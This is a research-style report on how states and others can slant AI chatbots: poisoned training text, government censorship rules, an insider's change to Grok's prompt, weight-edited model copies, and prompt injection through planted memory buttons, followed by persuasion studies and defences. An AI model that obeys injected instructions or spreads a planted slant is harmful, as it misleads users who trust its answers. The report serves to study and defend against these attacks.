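Adding clean data does not always dilute planted text. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which adding clean examples strengthened the planted behaviour, which was answering in German. This happened when the clean examples were sequences of numbers, but the behaviour did not appear at all when they were only general instructions. The results suggest that dilution is not a reliable defence in fine-tuning, but they provide little evidence about pretraining on the open web.

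Neither rule is likely to be quite right for disputed political claims. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when documents conflict, models rely partly on how often each claim occurs. If so, the attacker has to compete with other text on the same subject, and the size of the whole dataset matters less. Data voids would then be a weakness in training as well as in web search. A few thousand documents might be enough to establish a story about a village that nobody else has written about, but would have little effect in a debate as well covered as the ownership of Crimea.

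Common Crawl contains about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site. That is far more than 250, and more than the 10,000 documents with which Slocum and colleagues planted most of their plausible facts. But the pages cover a huge number of different stories, many of them ordinary news, and no one has published how many repeat any one false claim. Nor has anyone published a test of planting a disputed political claim in the pretraining data of a model as large as those the public uses.

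## What if the adversary controls or tampers with the system itself?

An outsider who plants text in training data cannot control what the developer keeps or what post-training removes, but people with power over the system itself do not face these limits. A government can regulate the developer, an employee can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, a stranger can publish an altered copy of a model, and a website can insert an instruction into a user's assistant. Of these, only government control over developers is well documented as a source of state influence.

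### Chinese rules and Chinese models

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. A company must file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The filing includes the company's rules for vetting training data, its test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, according to *Guided Intelligence* by Colville, Yang and colleagues, a China Media Project study with Swedish government funding. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the process, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

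A set of sample test questions, apparently written by a standards committee under the regulator, gives an idea of its priorities. One question, listed under separatism, asks how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. The only question about biological weapons asks how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu tested how Chinese models behave under these rules. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

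Unlike a refusal, a wrong answer doesn't show the user that something is missing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu could score. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes rather than censorship.

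Censored Chinese training data could explain part of the gap. But switching the questions to English changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain if Chinese models refuse more or work less well in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least, though its academic origins might also explain that.

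The rules are the most likely main cause of the refusals, although Pan and Xu do not claim that the rules caused them, because they only observed the models at particular times. In 2025, the regulator reported that companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during an enforcement campaign.

When the models do answer, their slant varies with language. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the centre also found DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre has a stake in the comparison because its work supports a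 government plan to promote American AI, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with its findings.

A model can follow a government's line more closely in English than in other languages. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, strongly defended China's policies in Xinjiang when answering in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when answering in Thai and Hindi.

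Chinese models do not favour China on everything. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than three Western models did, but it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher still. Western text in its training data may explain Macron's higher rating. When asked to rate Xi, DeepSeek often wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, then left them out of its answer. This suggests that the developer deliberately restricted those topics, although a model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it reached an answer.

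The restrictions also affect subjects outside China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about Russian forces' killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the model vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

### Where the 86% figure for Alice comes from

Alice is the AI assistant of Yandex, Russia's largest search company. Press reports often say that it endorses Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. The figure comes from an EU-funded study by Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research project Policy Genome. He asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian (Samokhodskyi, 2026, *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*).

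The Lithuanian organisation Res Publica reports that the 86% is six answers out of seven, and that two evaluators scored 126 answers in all. Seven questions, six chatbots and three languages make 126, so Samokhodskyi apparently used one answer per question from each chatbot in each language, and could not measure how much Alice's answers to the same question vary. Even if the questions were a random sample, six out of seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%.

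Each question concerned a well-known Kremlin narrative, such as the claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, so the questions were not a random sample. The result is good evidence that Alice supports the Kremlin's central claims about the war when someone asks in Russian, but it doesn't show how often Alice's other answers contain propaganda.

Alice refused six of the seven questions in English. In Ukrainian, it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice writing an accurate English answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. In one article, he wrote that Alice replaced the answer before users could see it. But in *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth*, an opinion piece for the Kyiv Independent, he wrote that this happened seconds later, which fits better with his having recorded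 it on screen.

In the recording, Alice's model produced the right answer, and a separate filter then appears to have removed it. This doesn't seem to fit the opinion piece's full title, which says Alice has "been trained to lie". Kimi's public chatbot behaved similarly when Colville and colleagues asked about Xinjiang and Taiwan. It began drawing on international sources, stopped, and displayed a refusal. A company can change a filter like this without retraining the model, so it can respond quickly to a new demand from its government.

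The recording doesn't show why Alice gave pro-Kremlin answers in Russian. They could come from its training, its instructions or the pages it retrieves. Samokhodskyi himself says in his description of the project, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, that it can't be used to prove intent or causality. He makes a stronger claim in his opinion piece, which calls Alice's Russian answers "an information weapon".

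There is some evidence of political pressure on Yandex. In May 2024, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, called its chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging political questions, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian chatbots slammed for dodging Ukraine war questions* (2024). That month, Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Kremlin's human rights council, complained that Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, would not answer "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). Later that year, Yandex's Dutch parent company finished selling its Russian business to Russian investors.

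By January 2026, Alice answered all seven of Samokhodskyi's questions in Russian, including the one about Bucha. Yandex may have given in to the pressure, but a newer model or a change in its search system could also explain the change. Alice still evades some questions. Mehmeti (2026) reports in *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’* that it refused and evaded more often than ChatGPT or DeepSeek in a 2025 test with 100 prompts, mostly about the Western Balkans.

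In Samokhodskyi's study, DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers endorsed Kremlin positions. Chinese rules probably weren't the cause, because they should have affected the other languages too. Russian-language sources or training text are a better explanation, so researchers should not attribute every slant in a Chinese model to Beijing.

### Does the slant survive retraining?

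Alice mainly reaches people who choose a Russian product, but Chinese models can reach people who don't know they are using one. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights and build on them, and many have licences that let developers do so without naming the original model. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

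Colville and colleagues tested some of these derived models, including one built on Qwen2.5 by Abeja, a Japanese company that has received government grants to develop AI. When the researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, it answered in Chinese, and in one response wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It described the disputed Senkaku Islands as under Japanese control when the question used only their Japanese name, but as Chinese since ancient times when the question also included the Chinese name.

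NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced answer in English when researchers asked about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When they misspelled "its" as "it's", the model answered that Taiwan had always been part of China. They repeated their questions only about three times, so chance may explain some of these switches. But *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) also found that some Chinese models kept their political slant after Japanese companies retrained them.

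Retraining probably leaves the slant in place because the new data seldom covers the slanted subjects. A developer who wants a model to write better Japanese or explain Islamic law has little reason to include examples about Xinjiang, so nothing in the new data contradicts what the model already learned about it.

Other ways of building on a Chinese model may pass on less of the slant. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another. When researchers asked one of DeepSeek's models about Uyghur detention camps, it generated the claim that there was no evidence they existed. A model distilled from it produced an answer that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). A distilled model may start from another developer's weights, and it learns from the original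 only what the chosen outputs contain, so it would learn little about Xinjiang from solutions to mathematics problems.

Retrieval can help too. Kimi K2 Thinking followed the government's line on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy when it had no internet access, but its developer's chatbot, which could search the web, gave balanced answers on both.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and report that none was completely free of Chinese government guidance. That is a strict standard, because they counted subtle emphasis as well as official slogans and did not measure how often either appeared. Their finding is therefore compatible with Albergotti's. A slant often survives light retraining, although such retraining can remove it.

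Governments that adopt these models can add their own slant. In English, a model built on Qwen2.5 by a university in the United Arab Emirates gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but its Arabic output described the same information as unreliable.

In the Oversight Board's test, American models also followed foreign speech laws, apparently without any government asking them to. Osmonbekov reports that in one case, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a protest flyer about Xi and wrote that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

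### One change to Grok's instructions

A company's employees can change a chatbot's answers much faster than a regulator can. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got an answer about the supposed genocide.

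xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, here meaning its standing instructions, at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change did not require any training, planted web pages or new weights, and it affected every conversation that used those instructions.

xAI's normal code review "was circumvented", according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not disclose who made the change or how, so outsiders cannot check whether one employee acted alone or a manager approved it. Grok's replies to users included the explanation that it had been instructed to accept the claim of white genocide as real, but chatbots often generate false explanations of this kind.

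If xAI's account is true, one person with the right access was enough to make the change. Even if the account is false and someone senior ordered the change, it needed very few people. Nothing suggests that a government was involved, but a government could recruit or threaten an employee with similar access. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, although he was used to pass on information about users, not to change what the site displayed.

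Users noticed the change within hours because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer. In February 2025, xAI blamed another unapproved change for an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. That instruction was less obvious, and users found it by getting Grok to reveal its instructions.

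After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). The published prompts help outsiders only if they are the ones in use, and they don't reveal changes to the weights or to a filter.

### Altered copies of open models

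Someone with no access to the developer can download an open-weight model, alter it and publish the copy under a name that people will mistake for the original's. The standard example, now mostly of historical interest, is a July 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. The company edited the weights that seemed to store one fact in GPT-J, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI. The altered model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon but otherwise behaved almost normally.

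Mithril uploaded the copy to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. On one standard test, the copy's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the change. Editing a finished model is also more direct than planting a backdoor through training data, because the attacker can check the result before publishing it.

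The demonstration did not test the hardest part, getting many people to use the altered copy. Developers will avoid it if they download from the official account or compare the file's digital fingerprint with the published one. Users of ordinary chatbots don't choose a model file, so to reach them an attacker would have to fool the company that runs the chatbot.

However, developers download modified models in large numbers. The second most downloaded derivative of one popular Qwen2.5 model is a version with its safety limits removed. Its maker disclosed the change, but the popularity of such copies shows that many developers will accept weights from a stranger.

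A copy of a model can differ from the original without anyone having tampered with it. Colville and colleagues cite studies in which models that developers had "de-censored" began censoring again after quantization, a common way of shrinking a model by storing its weights less precisely. An investigator who found a political slant in a copy would have to rule out accidents like this. There appears to be no public case of a state passing off an altered model as the original to spread its message.

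### Hidden instructions and planted memories

An attacker can also tamper with what a model receives from one user, without changing the model. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a model receives instructions and documents as a single sequence of text and has to infer which parts to obey. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the training doesn't work perfectly.

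An injected instruction normally affects only the conversation it appears in. But many assistants now have a memory that stores facts and preferences for later conversations. If the instruction gets into that memory, the assistant may treat it as the user's own wish for weeks.

Businesses already try to plant instructions in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes buttons on company websites that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. Free software makes it easy to add such a button to a website.

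The researchers counted attempts, mainly by examining links in emails, but did not measure how many people clicked or whether later answers changed. They note that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks on Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. Microsoft sells the security products it recommends for finding these links.

Every case involved a real business, and there appears to be no public evidence that a state has used planted memories for political influence. Microsoft was looking for promotional requests, so its results are weak evidence that no state has tried. A state broadcaster could adapt the technique with little change by putting the same kind of button under its articles. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that stores one outlet as the most reliable news source and then takes its headlines and framing from that outlet.

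It would mostly reach people who already visit the broadcaster's site, which seriously limits an operation that wants a new audience. A hidden instruction on a page that assistants retrieve could reach more people, but the page would first have to rank high enough in search, like any other page.

### Which route offers an adversary most?

An employee's change to the instructions reaches the most people for the least effort, but an obvious change is likely to become public within hours. Government control lasts much longer. Its existence is also easier to detect, because China publishes its rules and anyone can test the models, but outsiders cannot see a particular order to a company. A government could therefore require a more carefully worded version of the kind of change someone made to Grok, and no employee would have to evade a review.

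| Route | Access needed | Reach | Chance of discovery | Known political use by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the developer | Legal or political power over a company | All users of its chatbot, and some users of models built on its weights | High for a broad slant, low for a single order | Yes in China, through binding rules; probable in Russia |
| Change by an insider | One or a few employees who can edit the instructions | Every conversation that uses those instructions | High if the answers are off-topic, much lower if the change is subtle | No public case found |
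| Disguised copy of an open model | Skill at editing weights, and a convincing name | Whoever downloads the copy, plus their users | High if developers check the file's source, low if they rely on standard tests | No public case found |
| Prompt injection and planted memories | A web page, file or link that the assistant processes | Usually one user at a time; more if many assistants retrieve the page | Moderate: users can inspect stored memories, but may not think to | No public case found |

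## Do altered answers change what people believe?

No published study appears to have traced a change in anyone's beliefs to an operation aimed at AI models. Audits examine chatbots' answers but not their effect on readers, and persuasion experiments use chatbots that the researchers slanted themselves. Any estimate of the effect therefore has to combine evidence on how many people see altered answers with evidence on how much those answers change readers' beliefs.

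### How many people ask, and how many check the sources?

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a late September poll of 2,140 American adults, found that 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Three weeks later, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that only 8% were using chatbots for election information, in a survey of 5,273 adults. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI and asked about AI in general rather than chatbots.

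Getting news from chatbots is also uncommon. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an international survey, reports that 10% of people do so weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source of news. Most of the growth is among younger people and in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Heavy news consumers are the most likely to use chatbots this way, so many users have other sources to compare an answer with. But 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

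Of Pew's 8%, 71% had asked a chatbot to check the accuracy of something they had heard or read elsewhere about the candidates or issues. That is about 6% of all adults, and these questions are the most likely to bring up a planted story.

In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters also said they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. Information gaps can appear in major races too. When a West Virginia voter comparing two US Senate candidates asked ChatGPT about immigration, it answered that one of them had published less detail on the subject. An operator could fill such a gap by publishing a few pages.

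Surveys and browsing records differ widely on how often people open the sources. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of all people surveyed in 27 countries always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, but only 9% used chatbots for news at all. Among those who did, the figure was 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Survey respondents may overstate how often they check.

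Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, avoided that problem by recording the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a search page included a Google AI summary, people clicked on a source it cited in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The researchers collected the summaries the following month, when some may have cited different pages, so the 1% could be too low. That figure also covers searches on every subject, including many that give people no reason to check anything.

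A much smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but their click rate was still only about 12%. Twelve students are too few to generalise from, but their behaviour is closer to the browsing records than to the survey. If a chatbot names a Russian state outlet only in a link, many readers will probably never notice.

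### What happens when a chatbot sets out to persuade?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on political persuasion by chatbots, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinions 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

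The researchers also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of conversing. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its written message, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points. The figures for GPT-4.5 give almost the same estimate. A single chatbot answer is more like these messages than like a nine-minute debate, though every sentence of the messages argued for one side.

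Models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on providing information raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The same instruction made some models less accurate. Another AI model, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims accurate under this instruction and 78% under the other instructions.

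The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model told to give more facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

Effects on support for candidates were smaller. Before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports a shift of nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that the chatbot influenced people who opposed its candidate more than it influenced people who agreed with it, and that the models made more inaccurate claims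 when arguing for right-wing candidates.

These experiments mostly concern opinions, whereas many planted stories are false claims of fact. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to testing such claims in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points. Participants misled by the chatbot also trusted AI more afterward.

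When the researchers instructed the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, but it reduced belief about as well as before. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that invented information did not help. The difference in topics probably explains the conflict. A model can find true facts for either side of most political disputes, but few true facts support a conspiracy theory, so a model arguing for one has to rely on false claims. A fabricated story about Zelenskyy is more like a conspiracy theory in this respect.

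The instruction worked because GPT-4o could usually identify which of its arguments were false. A model that retrieves a planted story and finds nothing to contradict it could follow the same instruction and still repeat the story.

### When users do not know about the slant

In a few experiments, researchers slanted an AI system without telling participants. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans used a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. They first used it to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most treated the model like a search engine, and about 81% of first questions just asked what the subject was.

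The slanted models shifted participants' opinions in the direction of their slant in five of eight comparisons with the neutral model. In the other three, participants may already have agreed with the slanted model too much to shift much further. Republicans, for example, already tended to support the conservative positions. The conservative model had the largest effects, reducing support for liberal positions among both Democrats and Republicans.

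In a second task, participants divided a city budget between four services and asked the model for feedback. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Noticing the bias did not appear to protect people, but this result is only a correlation because Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign who noticed it.

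Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested something even closer to a planted answer. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health issues, so participants didn't have to talk to a chatbot. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary.

The summaries moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the control group to about its 60th percentile. Summaries stressing harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries stressing benefits had no clear effect on either. The benefit summaries influenced attitudes more among people who knew little about the issue, which is a concern for data voids, where few users will know much.

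Hidden persuasion can also fail. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) did not tell participants that the chatbot argued from a chosen set of values. Some participants moved towards the chatbot's position, but some whose values clashed with it moved away.

Secrecy probably helps the persuader on balance. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a manipulative chatbot moved beliefs 15.3 points towards its goal, but only 3.3 points when on-screen messages identified its tactics during the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning beforehand gave some protection. Experiments in which people know about the persuasion may therefore understate the effect of a hidden slant.

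### Why the results do not carry over to planted answers

Other features of the experiments push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most participants were recruited and had to exchange several messages with the model, and even Xu and colleagues chose the pages that people saw. Outside an experiment, an operator has to wait for someone to ask the right question, and the planted material may be one sentence or one citation in an answer that also includes other sources and a caveat.

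Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across their prompting strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. If that applied to a planted sentence, one sentence would move a reader by 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. This estimate is rough because the relationship is a correlation between types of conversation, and some sentences matter far more than others. A false report that a candidate has committed a crime could persuade readers more than a dozen statistics would.

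The control groups also differ from real life. Their participants had no persuasive conversation or saw no AI summary, but a person who couldn't ask a chatbot would usually search the web, where the same planted page may appear. In NPR and NewsGuard's test, chatbots challenged false stories more often than search engines did. A chatbot may therefore reduce the harm for some users, even if it sometimes repeats propaganda.

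A better experiment would let people ask a model their own questions, remove planted pages from what the model retrieves for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and measure everyone's beliefs before and some weeks after. An AI company could run this on its own product, though it would have to justify knowingly leaving the pages in for the other half. Academic researchers could run a smaller version with volunteers.

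### Is the effect too small to worry about?

Sceptics argue that altered answers are rare in normal use. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that when researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots in October 2026, 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error. NPR's example is an ordinary mistake about registration deadlines. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best chatbots correctly answered more than nine in ten multiple-choice questions about the day's news.

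The persuasion experiments also leave considerable doubt about how much altered answers would matter in everyday use. Hackenburg and colleagues question whether people would hold long political conversations with AI outside a study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello notes that the candidate experiments relied on volunteers and did not measure actual votes. Costello and colleagues found that a follow-up conversation correcting the false claims brought belief below its starting level. The mock social media posts that misled participants wrote also changed little, so these participants may not pass a false belief on.

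Sceptics also object that alarm about these operations helps the people who run them. A contractor can show its client a headline about infected chatbots as proof of success, and the Russian operators OpenAI banned in October 2026 were already looking for incidents to take credit for.

Warnings about chatbots can also make people distrust accurate answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Participants who were told beforehand that ChatGPT was politically biased changed their minds less, so the warning protected a misconception. A propagandist who cannot get a false story into a chatbot may still benefit if people stop believing the chatbot's corrections.

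The main reply to the sceptics is that small effects can add up across a large population. The average shift from a planted story would be roughly

share who ask × share of them who ask about the story × share of answers that repeat it × shift per misled person

No one has measured the second factor. Setting it to 100%, which is absurdly high, gives an upper limit for any choice of the others. The low estimate below uses Pew's 8%, the 5% of answers that confirmed false claims in Alyukov and colleagues' audit, and the four-point shift in support for American candidates. The high one uses AP-NORC's 21%, NewsGuard's 33.6% from March 2025, and the 13.6-point rise in belief in conspiracy theories:

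Low: 0.08 × 1 × 0.05 × 4 ≈ 0.02 points

High: 0.21 × 1 × 0.336 × 13.6 ≈ 0.96 points

If only one user in 20 asked about the story, even the high estimate would fall to about 0.05 points on a 100-point scale. These figures are too rough for a forecast, and they leave out repeated exposure and the fading of effects over time. But based on them, one planted story seems unlikely to change a large country's opinion through chatbots alone.

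The combined effect could be larger for an operation that plants many stories with the same message. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in the Science Media Centre's article that the experiments probably understate the effect, because they measured it after one brief conversation, while people use AI continually. He may be right, but the experiments did not test whether the effects of slightly slanted answers add up over months or whether people get used to such answers.

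The effect can also be small on average but large for a few people. Those who have just heard a false story are more likely than others to ask about it, and chatbots handle such questions worst. When the Stanford researchers changed one detail in each of a set of news questions to make the premise false, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The questions were again multiple-choice, so a chatbot could point out the false premise and still be marked wrong for its final choice.

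The effect can also be stronger in some languages. In the Stanford test, accuracy was about 90% in the other languages but 79.3% in Hindi, mainly because the chatbots failed to find the relevant Hindi articles and used English ones on the same broad subject. Accuracy in Russian was not low in that test. The concern with Russian is that assistants cited hostile-state sources in the Latvian election audit.

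In a country as small as Latvia, a few thousand votes can decide a seat in parliament, so an effect too small to notice in the United States could matter. But some Russian speakers there already follow Russian state media, so an assistant that repeats its claims tells them little new. Altered answers would do the most harm to people who avoid state media and trust an AI assistant to be more reliable.

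## What can be done, and at what cost?

Defenders can do little to stop adversaries from publishing. A hosting provider blocked three of the Social Design Agency's Wikipedia-style sites, but a new web address is cheap. The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes how RT and Sputnik evade the EU's ban with mirror sites, which are identical copies at unblocked addresses. Most defences therefore apply later, when a developer collects text, a search system chooses pages or a model writes an answer.

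### Filtering the training data

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, believes it is the first developer to have filtered Russian state propaganda out of a model's training data. Its base model, TildeOpen, covers 34 European languages. Tilde first removed sites on blocklists, including those that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, but still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that looks for words that often occur together, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that this removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

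The model lost little text overall, since 77.5 billion tokens of Russian remained. But the method sorts documents by subject, regardless of viewpoint, so it would probably remove an exiled Russian newspaper's report on the killings in Bucha along with state television's denial.

The researchers argue that Russian law justifies this. Publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison, so what Russians write about it online reflects suppression more than public opinion. The argument is good for sites in Russia but weaker for Russian-language journalism from Riga or Berlin. The researchers also assume that media in the other 33 languages express a range of views. One of those languages is Turkish, and Li and colleagues found that 91.4% of state media pages in Turkish came from controlled outlets.

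No one has measured whether the filter worked. The researchers could not afford to train a second model without it for comparison, and they did not test the finished model for political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Waight and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment offers some indirect support for the filter, because it showed that state media text can slant a model. But the same team found most of the Chinese state's wording on sites that would not be on any list of official outlets.

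Blocklists also miss text that an operator plants on someone else's site. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments would reach a training set, point out that current filters score each page as a whole. They suggest removing comments or filtering them separately. Developers could also track where text came from and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls to find newly added comments, and treat those as riskier.

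Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast people can post. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect many of them.

Graf and colleagues tested none of these measures. Stripping out every comment would be the simplest, but would also remove a lot of ordinary conversation and practical advice. The benefit might be small, since post-training had already removed most of the planted preferences from the study's larger models. Publishing the filters lets outsiders check a developer's choices, but it also lets an attacker test planted text against the filters before posting it.

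Removing something after training is much harder. Each document slightly changes many weights, and later documents change them again, so a developer can't find an RT article in the model and delete it. Retraining without the article would work, but even TildeOpen, a medium-sized model, took about 1.5 million GPU hours to train. Post-training takes less compute but may only hide what the model learned.

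DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl before training on them. It thinks audits matter most for smaller developers and makers of open-weight models, who rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it carefully. These developers could share a filtered copy and leave the archive itself intact for people who need it to study propaganda.

### Blocking sites when a chatbot searches

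A provider can block a site from retrieval quickly and cheaply, and can reverse the block just as quickly. The Global Disinformation Index proposes a regularly updated exclusion list of sites attributed to hostile states. But in its small trial with Claude, removing the sites from the search results made no clear difference to the answers. Of 34 answers, 10 agreed with the disputed claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

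One likely reason is that other sites carried the same claims. According to ExtraDienst's *KI umgeht EU-Sanktionen gegen russische Medien*, when Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked chatbots for reviews of the Russian press, some answered that the official sites were blocked and then found the material elsewhere, including on Russian online networks. Blocking an official site can therefore make an answer worse, because if a chatbot replaces RT with an obscure republisher, the user loses the clearest sign of where the story came from.

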